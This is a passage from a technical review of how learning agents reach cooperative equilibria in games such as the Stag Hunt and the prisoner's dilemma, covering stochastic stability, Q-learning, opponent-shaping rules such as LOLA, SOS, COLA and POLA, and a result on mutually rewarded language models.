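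Hare prevails in the long run in every row, but in the last row a population that started at Stag would stay there for about two billion times the age of the universe if each period took one second. In practice, the starting point decides the outcome in that row, just as it does without noise. With 10 players who make mistakes 10% of the time, Hare prevails almost at once.

A general difficulty with stochastic stability is that selection is sharpest when mistakes are rare, which is also when it takes longest. A proof that cooperation is stochastically stable is a kind of result about reaching cooperation, since it holds from every starting point, but it may apply only after more time than any learner will have.

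### Rules that favour efficient outcomes

A designer can choose a learning rule whose mistakes lead agents to a better outcome, but the obvious candidate, logit learning, can still favour a worse one. Under logit learning, agents choose an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its payoff. In potential games, this leads from any start to a maximum of the potential function, which measures what agents gain by changing their own actions, not how well they do overall. In the Stag Hunt, the first hunter to switch from Hare to Stag loses 3 and the second gains 1, so the potential is 2 lower at mutual Stag than at mutual Hare. Logit learning therefore favours Hare when exploration is rare.

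*Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) presents a rule designed to favour the better equilibrium. Each agent sees only its own payoffs and may not know that it is in a game. It remembers a usual action, the payoff it expects from that action, and a mood.

A content agent plays its usual action but, with a small probability ε, tries another. If the experiment yields a higher payoff than expected, the agent may adopt the new action, and the chance of this rises with the gain. When the agent hasn't experimented, a rise in its payoff makes it hopeful and a fall makes it watchful. If a watchful agent's payoff is still low in the next round, it becomes discontent. A discontent agent picks actions at random in every round until it accepts one and becomes content again. The probability of accepting an action with payoff u is ε^F(u), where F is a function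 that falls as u rises, so agents are more likely to accept actions with higher payoffs.

To see why this helps, take Skyrms's Stag Hunt but let a lone Hare hunter earn 2.9 instead of 3. Suppose both agents are content with Hare, and one of them tries Stag in two successive rounds. It earns 0 both times and keeps Hare as its usual action, but its partner's payoff drops from 3 to 2.9 in both rounds. The partner becomes discontent and starts to choose at random. Once the partner happens to hunt Stag in two successive rounds, the first agent becomes discontent too. Both then choose at random until they settle.

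The same thing happens when both are content with Stag and one of them tries Hare twice. Leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments, so the risk of hunting Stag alone no longer puts Stag at a disadvantage. The agents also settle more easily on Stag, because both accept mutual Stag with probability ε^(2F(4)) and mutual Hare with the smaller probability ε^(2F(3)). As ε shrinks, they spend a growing share of their time at Stag.

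Pradelski and Young prove a result for every game with generic payoffs and at least one pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. From any start, agents following the rule spend a high proportion of all periods in an efficient equilibrium if ε is small enough. An efficient equilibrium is one with the highest total payoff of all the pure equilibria. The agents keep leaving it and coming back, so the theorem does not establish convergence. No rule of this kind with finite memory can guarantee convergence in all such games.

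"Generic" excludes games with coincidences in their payoffs, such as Skyrms's original game. Hare always yields 3 in that game, so a partner's actions can never make a Hare hunter discontent, which is why the example needed the change to 2.9.

Lowering ε increases the share of time the agents spend at Stag, but it also slows their moves between equilibria. Suppose F falls in a straight line from 0.24 at a payoff of 0 to 0.04 at a payoff of 4. Then F(3) is 0.09, and apart from a constant factor, the ratio of time at Stag to time at Hare is ε^(−0.1). With ε = 0.01, this ratio is about 1.6. Raising it to 10 requires ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and since leaving an equilibrium takes two experiments, the agents would then stay at whichever one they are in for something like 10²⁰ rounds. A steeper F improves the trade-off, but more agents make it worse because the random search has to find the right combination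 of actions, and 20 agents with two actions each have about a million combinations.

Marden, Pao and Young (2014), in *Achieving pareto optimality through distributed learning*, drop the requirement that the outcome be an equilibrium. Their agents also switch between content and discontent, but almost any change in payoff, even an improvement, can make a content agent discontent. If all agents follow this learning rule in a game with generic payoffs, they play the combination of actions with the highest total payoff a high percentage of the time.

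The two rules select different outcomes in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With Skyrms's payoffs, the total is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if one player defects and 4 if both do. Marden and colleagues' rule selects mutual cooperation because it has the highest total, while Pradelski and Young's selects mutual defection, the only equilibrium. An agent that abandoned Marden and colleagues' rule and always defected would gain whenever its partner cooperated. This matters when the agents have different owners, but not when one engineer controls all of them, as with the turbines in a wind farm.

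### Noise that fades

Many learners explore less over time. If their exploration fades quickly enough, they eventually settle in one basin, and the question is which basins they can still reach.

In the example with 100 players, suppose the mistake rate in period t is t^(−s). In that period, the population leaves Stag with probability roughly t^(−25s) and leaves Hare with probability roughly t^(−76s). It eventually stops leaving an equilibrium if that equilibrium's probabilities have a finite sum over time, which requires 25s > 1 for Stag and 76s > 1 for Hare.

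| How fast mistakes fade | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| s at most 1/76 | the population keeps moving, but spends almost all its time at Hare |
| s above 1/76 and at most 1/25 | it settles at Hare with probability 1 |
| s above 1/25 | it settles at either, depending on the start and on chance |

Selection by mistakes persists only if the mistake rate falls extremely slowly. Even at s = 1/25, halving the rate takes 34 million times as long as the population has already been playing. Any practical schedule for reducing the rate falls in the last row of the table.

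Michel Benaïm's work on stochastic approximation gives a condition under which an attractor can still capture learners that take small, shrinking steps. A state is attainable if, after any given time, the process has a positive probability of coming within any given distance of it. If an attractor's basin contains an attainable state, the process converges to that attractor with positive probability, provided the noise and the step sizes meet standard conditions. The proof relies on the fact that a process that enters the basin late enough will probably stay there, and the probability that it stays is the lock-in probability discussed earlier.

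A positive probability can be very small. Suppose two agents in Skyrms's original Stag Hunt learn by REINFORCE with step size 1/n. At step 1,000, both hunt Stag with probability 0.5, so they are in the Hare basin. Each round in which both hunt Stag raises both probabilities, and about 40 such rounds in a row would carry them past 0.75 and into the Stag basin. The probability of that run is about 1 in 10¹⁶. Other sequences could also take them there, so the total probability of reaching the Stag basin is higher, but Benaïm's theorem shows only that it is above zero. If Hare's basin also contains an attainable state, the theorem applies equally to Hare, so it shows that both outcomes are possible but not which one will occur.

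### Q-learners without memory

In the prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners can end up cooperating even if they can't remember the last round. Each agent then keeps only two value estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It cannot punish a defection, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) nonetheless prove in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning* that, for some payoffs, these agents almost always cooperate under one common exploration rule.

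The proof assumes that exploration is extremely rare and that the learning rate is α = 1, so each estimate is the payoff the agent got the last time it took that action. Suppose both agents are defecting, and each remembers P for defection and S for cooperation. If only one tries cooperation, it gets S again and its estimates don't change. If both try it in the same round, each gets R, which is more than P, and they continue to cooperate.

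Cooperation lasts until one agent tries defection. This agent gets T and defects again in the next round, while its partner gets S and switches to defection. Both then get P, which is less than R, the first agent's stored value for cooperation. The first agent therefore cooperates once more, gets S, and returns to defection, so both are defecting again within a few rounds. A single exploration is thus enough to end cooperation, whereas starting it requires both agents to explore at the same time.

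Under ε-greedy exploration, agents explore at the same rate whatever their estimates are. With ε = 0.01, two defectors both try cooperation in the same round about once in 40,000 rounds, but one of two cooperators tries defection about once in 100. Waltman and Kaymak prove that defection prevails for all payoffs as ε goes to zero.

Boltzmann exploration makes an action rarer the worse it looks. If its estimate is lower than the other by g, the agent tries it with a probability of about e^(−g/τ), where τ is a parameter called the temperature. Two defectors each have a gap of P − S to overcome, while a cooperator that tries defection has a gap of R − P. As the temperature approaches zero, the agents therefore spend almost all their time cooperating if

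R − P > 2(P − S),

and defecting if the inequality is reversed. Skyrms's payoffs give 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so these agents defect. With T = 10, R = 9, P = 1 and S = 0, the condition holds easily, since 8 is more than 2. At a temperature of 0.25, the agents would leave mutual defection after roughly 3,000 rounds and mutual cooperation after about 4 × 10¹³.

This cooperation rests on an outdated estimate. Each agent estimates that defection yields P because its partner was also defecting the last time it tried, but defecting now would yield T. The agents almost never test this estimate, so they can keep cooperating even though cooperation is not a best reply. The standard argument that Q-learners must be playing best replies once they have converged, since their environment has stopped changing, therefore fails here.

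Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, extends both theorems to any learning rate, using Young's trees. When α is below 1, two defectors have to explore cooperation together several times before their estimates for it exceed P. If q_l is the estimate just before the lth joint attempt, and they need z attempts, Boltzmann learners with equal learning rates and temperatures cooperate in the long run if

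2(P − q₁) + 2(P − q₂) + ... + 2(P − q_z) < R − P.

With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of α = 0.05, the estimates before each attempt are 0, 0.45 and about 0.88. The left side of the condition is about 3.3, which is below 8, so cooperation prevails. A lower α requires more attempts, and below about 0.016 defection prevails. Dolgopolov proves that for any payoffs, a low enough learning rate makes defection the only stochastically stable outcome, and that one slow learner is enough to cause this. The temptation payoff T doesn't appear in the condition.

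Under ε-greedy exploration, defection prevails at every learning rate. A smaller learning rate protects cooperators from a single exploration, but the effects of repeated explorations add up. Each time an agent defects alone, it earns a reward of 10 and its estimate for defection rises. That estimate doesn't fall while its partner cooperates. With α = 0.05, it climbs from 1 to above 9 after 43 lone defections, however far apart they are. To escape from defection, both agents must still explore at the same time.

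Waltman and Kaymak also ran simulations in which exploration faded over 500,000 periods. The table shows how many of 50 pairs were cooperating at the end.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Exploration | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | Boltzmann | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | ε-greedy | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 2, 0 | Boltzmann | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
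| 10, 9, 2, 0 | ε-greedy | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | Boltzmann | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 10, 6, 2, 0 | ε-greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 3, 0 | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dolgopolov's condition fits all the Boltzmann results. It predicts cooperation wherever at least 48 pairs cooperated and defection wherever at most one did. In the two cases where 9 and 10 pairs cooperated, the two sides of the condition's inequality are equal.

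Under ε-greedy exploration, by contrast, 48 pairs cooperated with payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 and the lowest learning rate, although defection is the only stochastically stable outcome. The stability theorem is correct about the long run, but it gives the wrong prediction for half a million periods. It applies when agents play forever at a fixed exploration rate and that rate is then taken to zero, whereas exploration in the simulations started high and faded in a limited time. With these payoffs, three joint attempts at cooperation in quick succession are enough to make both agents prefer it. This happens easily while exploration is frequent, and it takes many lone defections to undo.

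### Sampling noise in learners with memory

Agents that remember the last round can sustain cooperation in equilibrium. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied how often such agents learn to cooperate. Their agents use Expected SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning, with ε-greedy exploration. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = 0, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 in one of the two versions.

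Barfuss and Meylahn first derive how exploration changes the conditions for stability, assuming that the agents know their average payoffs exactly. For win-stay, lose-shift, the condition becomes

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

Without exploration, the threshold is the same as before, 0.5 for these payoffs. It rises to 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and to 0.93 at ε = 0.3. Exploration makes the strategy harder to sustain because each stray defection leads to a round of mutual defection, which lowers both agents' payoffs.

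The size of the basin depends strongly on the learning rate. If each agent jumps straight to its best reply, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies (1.6%) lead to win-stay, lose-shift. If the agents take smaller steps but know the averages exactly, they reach it from at most 40 to 50% of random starts. Barfuss and Meylahn estimated that share by running the exact equations from 250 starts for each setting, and found that the learning rate and ε both had to be below about 0.1.

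The agents then learn from samples. They play a batch of a few thousand rounds, update their estimates from what happened, and start a new batch. Larger batches make the estimates less noisy. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, the share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80%, about twice the best share without sampling noise. In some other settings it came close to 100%.

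The shares of the other two strategies first rose and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges agents from Always Defect and Grim Trigger more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. This is the logic of counting mistakes, but nobody has proved it for these learners, as Barfuss and Meylahn acknowledge. The doubling is a simulation result, and it compares different settings. The main noisy runs used a learning rate of 0.3, at which exact learners do worse than their best 40 to 50%. At equal settings, noise may therefore help more than the comparison suggests.

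Here too, cooperation took many rounds to emerge, on the order of 100,000 for the batch learners and about a million for agents that update after every round. Too little exploration slowed them down, and an exploration rate of ε = 0.3 kept cooperation low. Barfuss and Meylahn think a well-known early experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between two learners partly because its runs were too short.

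### Exploration as a steady pull

Exploration can also change the basins themselves, without random shocks. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that get a bonus of η times the entropy of their action probabilities. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the bonus rewards agents for keeping their behaviour varied.

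For an agent with two actions, let x be the probability of cooperating and z = log(x/(1 − x)) its preference for cooperation. If D is the amount by which cooperation is currently worth more than defection, the learning rule is

dz/dt = D − ηz.

The second term pulls every preference back towards zero, so a preference lasts only if its action continues to earn a higher payoff. Without this term, an agent that has built up a strong preference for defection needs a long time to lose it. The equation assumes that agents estimate values much faster than they change their behaviour, so that randomness averages out.

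Geng and colleagues prove two general results for this rule. Without exploration, an equilibrium in which every agent plays every action with positive probability is never an attractor. With exploration, such an equilibrium is an attractor exactly when η exceeds the rate at which small deviations would grow without exploration.

Their results on cooperation come from numerical calculations for a single game. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. Any defection ruins the environment, and both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. With γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium, because a defector gains 1 at once but loses far more later. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can protect the environment alone.

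Solving the equation for two agents that start with the same probability of cooperating gives these outcomes:

| Exploration η | Where the agents end |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | near-full cooperation if they start above 47%, otherwise 13% cooperation |
| 1.5 | near-full cooperation from every mixed start |
| 3 | near-full cooperation if they start above 82%, otherwise 52% |
| 5.5 | 51% cooperation from every mixed start |

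For agents that start with different probabilities of cooperating, Geng and colleagues find that the cooperative basin covers about half of the square of starting probabilities at η = 0.5 and all of its interior at η = 1.5. The intermediate level of exploration at η = 1.5 removes the defective attractor, because agents that would otherwise always defect cooperate often enough to learn that a healthy environment is worth keeping. More exploration than this works against cooperation, because exploration also weakens a preference for cooperating.

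When η is above zero, the resting points are not exact Nash equilibria, because the agents' objective also favors varying their actions. At η = 1.5, the difference is negligible because the agents defect less than once in a million rounds. At η = 5.5, they defect about half the time, even though cooperation is worth more.

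## Learning rules that take the other agent's learning into account

Exploration can enlarge a cooperative basin without any agent aiming for that. In opponent-aware learning, an agent deliberately takes into account how its own behaviour changes what the other agent learns.

Suppose two policy-gradient agents in Skyrms's Stag Hunt both hunt Stag with probability 0.7. Stag then earns 2.8 and Hare earns 3, so both agents drift towards Hare and end up with 3 each. If one agent had first raised its probability to just above 0.8, the pair would have been in the Stag basin and both would have ended up with 4. A policy-gradient agent never gives up payoff now to influence its partner's learning, because it calculates its gradient as if its partner's behaviour were fixed.

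### The extra term in LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a rule known as LOLA that does make such investments. A LOLA agent maximises the reward it expects after its partner's next learning step. It assumes that the partner uses policy gradient, so that this step is η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. Here η is the look-ahead, the size of the step that the agent expects its partner to take. To a first approximation, the agent's reward after the step is

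V₁ + η (∂V₂/∂θ₂)(∂V₁/∂θ₂).

The agent then differentiates this with respect to its own parameter θ₁. Foerster and colleagues let θ₁ act on the added product only through the partner's step, which gives the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The extra term is the product of how much the agent gains when its partner's behaviour changes and how much the agent's own behaviour changes its partner's gradient.

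In the Stag Hunt, V₁ = 4pq + 3(1 − p) and V₂ = 4pq + 3(1 − q), so the first effect is 4p and the second is 4. With very small steps, p therefore changes at rate 4q − 3 + 16ηp and q at rate 4p − 3 + 16ηq. As before, a probability stops when it reaches 0 or 1. For the two agents at 0.7, a look-ahead of η = 0.05 adds 0.56 to each agent's gradient of −0.2, so both now learn to hunt Stag.

Adding the two rates gives

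d(p + q)/dt = (4 + 16η)(p + q) − 6.

The separatrix is the line where this is zero, p + q = 3/(2 + 8η), as long as η is at most 1/4.

| Look-ahead η | Separatrix | Size of the Stag basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (policy gradient) | p + q = 1.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.05 | p + q = 1.25 | 28.1% |
| 0.125 | p + q = 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | p + q = 0.75 | 71.9% |

The basin in the last row matches that of two prosocial agents that weight both rewards equally, even though each LOLA agent optimizes only its own reward.

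Mutual Hare remains an attractor for every η. An agent that always hunts Hare gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by influencing its partner, and the extra term 16ηp is zero. If both agents' probabilities of hunting Stag start below 3/(4 + 16η), both fall to zero. This threshold is 0.375 at η = 0.25 and 0.15 at η = 1.

That depends on a coincidence in Skyrms's payoffs. If Hare paid 3.5 against a Stag hunter and 3 against a Hare hunter, a Hare hunter would benefit from a partner who hunts Stag. The extra term at mutual Hare would then be 1.75η, enough to push both agents away from Hare once η exceeded about 1.7. But a look-ahead that large assumes that a partner can jump from one end of its range to the other in a single step.

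### LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Agents in a repeated game can influence each other's learning by rewarding cooperation. An agent that starts to reciprocate may gain little at first, but it increases its partner's incentive to cooperate, and LOLA's extra term includes this effect in the agent's update.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.96 and one round of memory. Each agent receives −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. They ran 50 pairs of agents for each rule, both with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from play.

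| Learning rule | Gradients | Average reward per round | Reported rate of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | exact | −1.98 | 20.8% |
| LOLA | exact | −1.06 | 81.0% |
| Policy gradient | estimated | −1.98 | 20.0% |
| LOLA | estimated | −1.17 | 66.4% |

The rates in the last column can't be shares of the 50 runs, because 81% of 50 is 40.5. Reading them as shares of pairs that cooperated also doesn't fit the rewards, because the policy-gradient pairs would have averaged about −1.8 if a fifth of them had cooperated. The rewards are easier to interpret. If every pair had either always cooperated or always defected, an average of −1.06 would mean that 94% of pairs cooperated, and −1.17 would mean 83%.

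These runs started from random strategies, so they estimate the size of a basin under one distribution of starting strategies. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 300 runs, drawing the starting strategies from a normal distribution with unit variance, centred on a 1/2 probability of cooperating. LOLA again mostly learned tit-for-tat, and policy gradient mostly learned to defect. If the unit variance refers to log-odds, 95% of the starting probabilities lie between 0.12 and 0.88. The sample then contains almost no pairs that start close to Always Defect, so the results are little evidence of whether LOLA can lead agents out of established defection.

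### What SOS, COLA and POLA repaired

Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA can move agents away from an equilibrium that they have already reached. Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. The riders push with forces x and y, and they want to minimise the losses

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Each rider wants to push forwards, but both lose if their forces, x and y, don't nearly cancel. Policy gradient comes to rest wherever x + y = 1, where the average loss is 0. Each LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. With a look-ahead of 0.1, LOLA riders come to rest at x + y = 4/3, where the average loss is 4/9.

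To find the cause, Letcher and colleagues separated two effects of looking ahead. An agent can respond to the step it expects its partner to take, and it can also try to change that step. The LookAhead rule does only the first. They prove that it converges to stable fixed points if it starts near them and takes small enough steps, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it mostly defects.

In the Stag Hunt, LookAhead agents anticipate each other's moves, which adds 16ηp − 12η to the first agent's gradient. The sum p + q then changes at rate (4 + 16η)(p + q − 3/2), so the separatrix is still p + q = 3/2. From almost every start, LookAhead agents end up exactly where policy-gradient agents would.

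Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, switches between the two rules by degrees. It uses LOLA's full attempt to influence the partner when this doesn't conflict with LookAhead, and reduces it when the two pull in opposing directions or when the gradients are close to zero. Letcher and colleagues prove three things about SOS with small enough steps:

- It converges to a stable fixed point from nearby starts.
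- If it converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the original game.
- Near a strict saddle, such as the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, almost no start leads to the saddle.

In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS brought the average loss to zero. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did.

The convergence theorem is a result about keeping cooperation, but it does not cover mutual Stag, because it defines a fixed point as a state where every agent's gradient is zero. At mutual Stag both gradients are 1, and the agents stop only because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the agents adjust log-odds instead of probabilities, mutual Stag corresponds to infinite log-odds.

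The safeguard also loses some of LOLA's gains. Two SOS agents that start with equal probabilities of hunting Stag must move in the same direction as LookAhead, so they reach Stag only if they start above 0.75. With a look-ahead of 0.05, two LOLA agents need only start above 0.625. The pair that started at 0.7 therefore ends at Hare under SOS.

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) examines a different weakness of LOLA. Each LOLA agent assumes that its partner uses policy gradient, which is false when both use LOLA. One remedy is to assume that the partner uses LOLA, then that the partner assumes the same of the agent, and so on. But the steps planned at successive levels may not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead of 1 and x + y = 1, each rider's planned step is 0 at the first level and 4, 12 and 28 at the next three.

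COLA instead trains neural networks to find a pair of update rules f₁ and f₂ that correctly predict each other. The condition for the first agent is

f₁ = η ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁,

where f₂ itself depends on θ₁, and the second agent's condition has the same form. Letcher had suggested in earlier work that LOLA's false assumption caused its arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that this is wrong, because the tandem game has a consistent pair of rules that preserves none of the stable fixed points. They also prove an advantage of consistency. In a simple zero-sum game, LOLA and SOS diverge whenever the look-ahead is above 1, while every linear consistent rule converges at any look-ahead.

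In the Stag Hunt we can solve the consistency conditions by hand if we ignore the limits at 0 and 1 when predicting the partner's step. The table compares the rules at η = 0.05. LOLA has two rows because Letcher and colleagues restored a part of its derivative that the original version drops.

| Rule | Added to the first agent's gradient | Separatrix | Size of the Stag basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | nothing | p + q = 1.5 | 12.5% |
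| LookAhead | 0.8p − 0.6 | p + q = 1.5 | 12.5% |
| LOLA, original | 0.8p | p + q = 1.25 | 28.1% |
| LOLA, full derivative | 1.6p − 0.6 | p + q = 1.29 | 25.5% |
| Consistent rule | 1.74p + 0.35q − 0.75 | p + q = 1.23 | 29.5% |

Correct predictions thus make the basin slightly larger than it is under the full version of LOLA, but the size of the look-ahead matters far more. Willi and colleagues found that it also mattered in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At a look-ahead of 0.03, every rule they tried ended in mutual defection. At 1.0, COLA learned a noisy variant of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total payoff, although its networks satisfied the consistency conditions less accurately than in the other games.

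*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) showed that LOLA's outcome also depends on how each agent's parameters represent its strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA usually learns tit-for-tat when each agent has one parameter for each situation. When Zhao and colleagues mixed these parameters together in a reversible way, LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat, even though the agents could still represent exactly the same strategies. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection.

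The Stag Hunt shows the same sensitivity. If both agents adjust log-odds instead of probabilities, LOLA's extra term is multiplied by [q(1 − q)]², which is at most 1/16, relative to the ordinary gradient. With η = 0.05, two agents that start with the same probability of playing Stag reach Stag only if that probability is above 0.745, compared with 0.625 when they adjust probabilities. Most of the benefit disappears, although the game, the strategies and the look-ahead are the same.

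POLA, the rule proposed by Zhao and colleagues, measures the size of a step by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Each agent maximises its reward after its partner's expected response, minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy, and it expects its partner to do the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that if two pairs of agents behave the same way before an update, they also do so afterwards, even if their policies are parameterised differently. The theorem assumes that each maximisation has a single solution, and it doesn't cover convergence or which equilibrium the agents reach. The exact update is usually too hard to compute, so the experiments use approximations. Agents using these learned to cooperate more reliably than LOLA agents in several games.

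### Entry as a probability

None of these theorems is about entry. Shcherbinin and colleagues make entry the object of study. They choose a criterion, such as the highest payoff, that picks out a set of target equilibria. The target region B is the union of the certified regions around them. For a learning rule A and a number of updates T, the entry probability is

p_entry(A, T) = Pr(φ_T ∈ B),

where φ_T is the state of all the agents after T updates. The probability covers both the random start and the noise in learning. It includes agents that were in B from the beginning, and excludes agents that entered and left again before time T.

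The rule they study is Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help agents adapt quickly. It looks several learning steps ahead and adds two corrections to the policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates. The peer-learning correction, which resembles LOLA's extra term, accounts for how that policy affects other agents' updates.

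In the Stag Hunt, the cooperative basin covered 27.0% of the 441 starting points on the grid under policy gradient and 42.6% under Meta-MAPG. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each version on the same 100 random seeds to find out which correction was responsible for the increase.

| Learning rule | Cooperation in the Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
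| With the own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With the peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for the whole improvement in the Stag Hunt and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the difference between 32% and 37% is well within the margin of error. In the Stag Hunt, the improvement came from starts near the separatrix, and no point on the grid switched from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting. Larger steps alone do not explain the improvement, because policy gradient with equally large steps reached only 27.2%. Strengthening the corrections steadily raised the share of starts that led to cooperation, up to 62.8% at the highest strength tried.

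### Does a larger certified region mean more entry?

Shcherbinin and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that the certified region grows if the correction is weak enough and satisfies an alignment condition. They conclude that entry becomes more likely if a starting point is more likely to fall in the larger region than in the original one.

This proviso matters when, for example, both agents in the Stag Hunt start with a probability of hunting Stag between 0.4 and 0.6, as many learners do. LOLA with η = 0.05 more than doubles the Stag basin, but the two probabilities must sum to more than 1.25 to fall inside it, and here they sum to at most 1.2. Every pair therefore still ends up hunting Hare, and the entry probability is zero under both rules.

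Even when the proviso holds, a larger certified region does not prove a larger basin, because a certified region gives only a lower bound on the basin. In the Stag Hunt, the certified region of ordinary policy gradient covers 9.8% of the square, while its true basin covers 12.5%. A new rule whose certified ball covered 11% could therefore still have a smaller basin than policy gradient.

The alignment condition is also a poor guide to what happens in the Stag Hunt. It requires the correction to pull more strongly towards the equilibrium as the agents move away from it. LOLA's term 16ηp fails this condition because it is strongest at mutual Stag and weakens as p falls. Yet at η = 0.05 the term enlarges the basin, and it also enlarges the ball where the drift condition holds from 9.8% to 22.1% of the square.

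Shcherbinin and colleagues measured the direction of Meta-MAPG's first correction at each point on the grid. It pointed mostly towards mutual Stag, with an average cosine of 0.83, where 1 would mean exactly towards it. This supports the idea that the correction steers agents towards cooperation. But they did not measure whether Meta-MAPG meets the theorem's condition, which is about how the correction changes from point to point.

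A permanent correction can shift the point where the agents come to rest, so Shcherbinin and colleagues propose applying the correction at first and then letting it fade. They prove that the agents then converge to the original equilibrium with probability 1. They assume, but do not prove, that the agents are in the certified region when the correction starts to fade and that they stay there afterwards.

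In the Stag Hunt, fading made no clear difference. Over 80 seeds, 42.5% of pairs cooperated when LOLA's correction faded and 41.25% when it did not, compared with 31.25% under policy gradient. The payoffs suggest that this is because, at mutual Stag, the correction pushes both agents further towards a limit they have already reached, so keeping it permanently does not move them away.

### Neural networks and language models

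The improvement is much less clear for agents with neural networks. Foerster and colleagues trained LOLA agents in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid and collect coins. An agent gets one point for any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. If both agents take every coin they can reach, their average score is zero.

Policy-gradient agents collected coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's network parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour. These figures come from 10 training runs, which is too few to estimate reliably how often training fails.

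Shcherbinin and colleagues tested approximate versions of their corrections in five environments, with 25 seeds for each rule. One environment was a level of the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks have to pass ingredients across a counter because neither can make soup alone.

| Learning rule | Mean final return | Median | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.10 | 0 | 34.5 |
| Own-learning only | 0.06 | 0 | 0.75 |
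| Peer-learning only | 4.77 | 0 | 117 |
| Both | 2.71 | 0 | 33 |
| Both, then switched off | 0.21 | 0 | 2.25 |

The peer-learning correction has the highest mean, but one seed accounts for nearly all of it. The mean of the other 24 is about 0.1. When the corrections were switched off halfway through training, none of the 25 pairs learned the task. This is consistent with the theorem about fading corrections, because these pairs had probably not entered a cooperative basin by then.

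In three communication and navigation tasks, the rules performed about equally well or equally badly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neural networks, every rule tested ended in mutual defection. Shcherbinin and colleagues call the neural-network results fragile and don't claim that the method scales.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about basins for language models, in a setting that is not a social dilemma. Two models each answer the same question several times, without access to the correct answer. Each model gets a reward when its answer matches the majority of the other model's answers. The models use an ordinary learning rule and are connected through the reward. Neither can gain by exploiting the other, but they can agree on a wrong answer as well as on the right one.

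Let p_A and p_B be the two models' probabilities of answering correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that both models converge to the correct answer if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and to an incorrect one if it starts below 1, whereas a model rewarded for matching its own majority converges to the correct answer only if its own probability starts above 1/2. The proof treats a single question, combines all wrong answers into one, and uses average updates with very small steps. It also omits two standard parts of the training algorithm that limit how far a model can move.

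Suppose one model starts with a 0.9 probability of giving the correct answer and the other with 0.2. If each is rewarded for agreeing with itself, only the first learns the correct answer, but if each is rewarded for agreeing with the other, both learn it, because their starting probabilities add up to 1.1, which is more than 1. With uniformly distributed starting probabilities, the basin where both end up correct grows from 25% to 50% of starting points.

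However, the basin where both models end up wrong grows by the same amount. If the models start at 0.7 and 0.2, the first would learn the correct answer alone, but together both learn a wrong one. Averaged over uniform starts, each model ends up correct half the time under either method. Mutual reward therefore helps only if the starts are above the separatrix more often than below it, or if the models' strengths complement each other.

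Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models from different families, giving one model in each pair rephrased questions. The four models' average scores on seven benchmarks rose by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points. These scores measure accuracy after training, so they don't test where the separatrix is.

### Would anyone choose such a rule?

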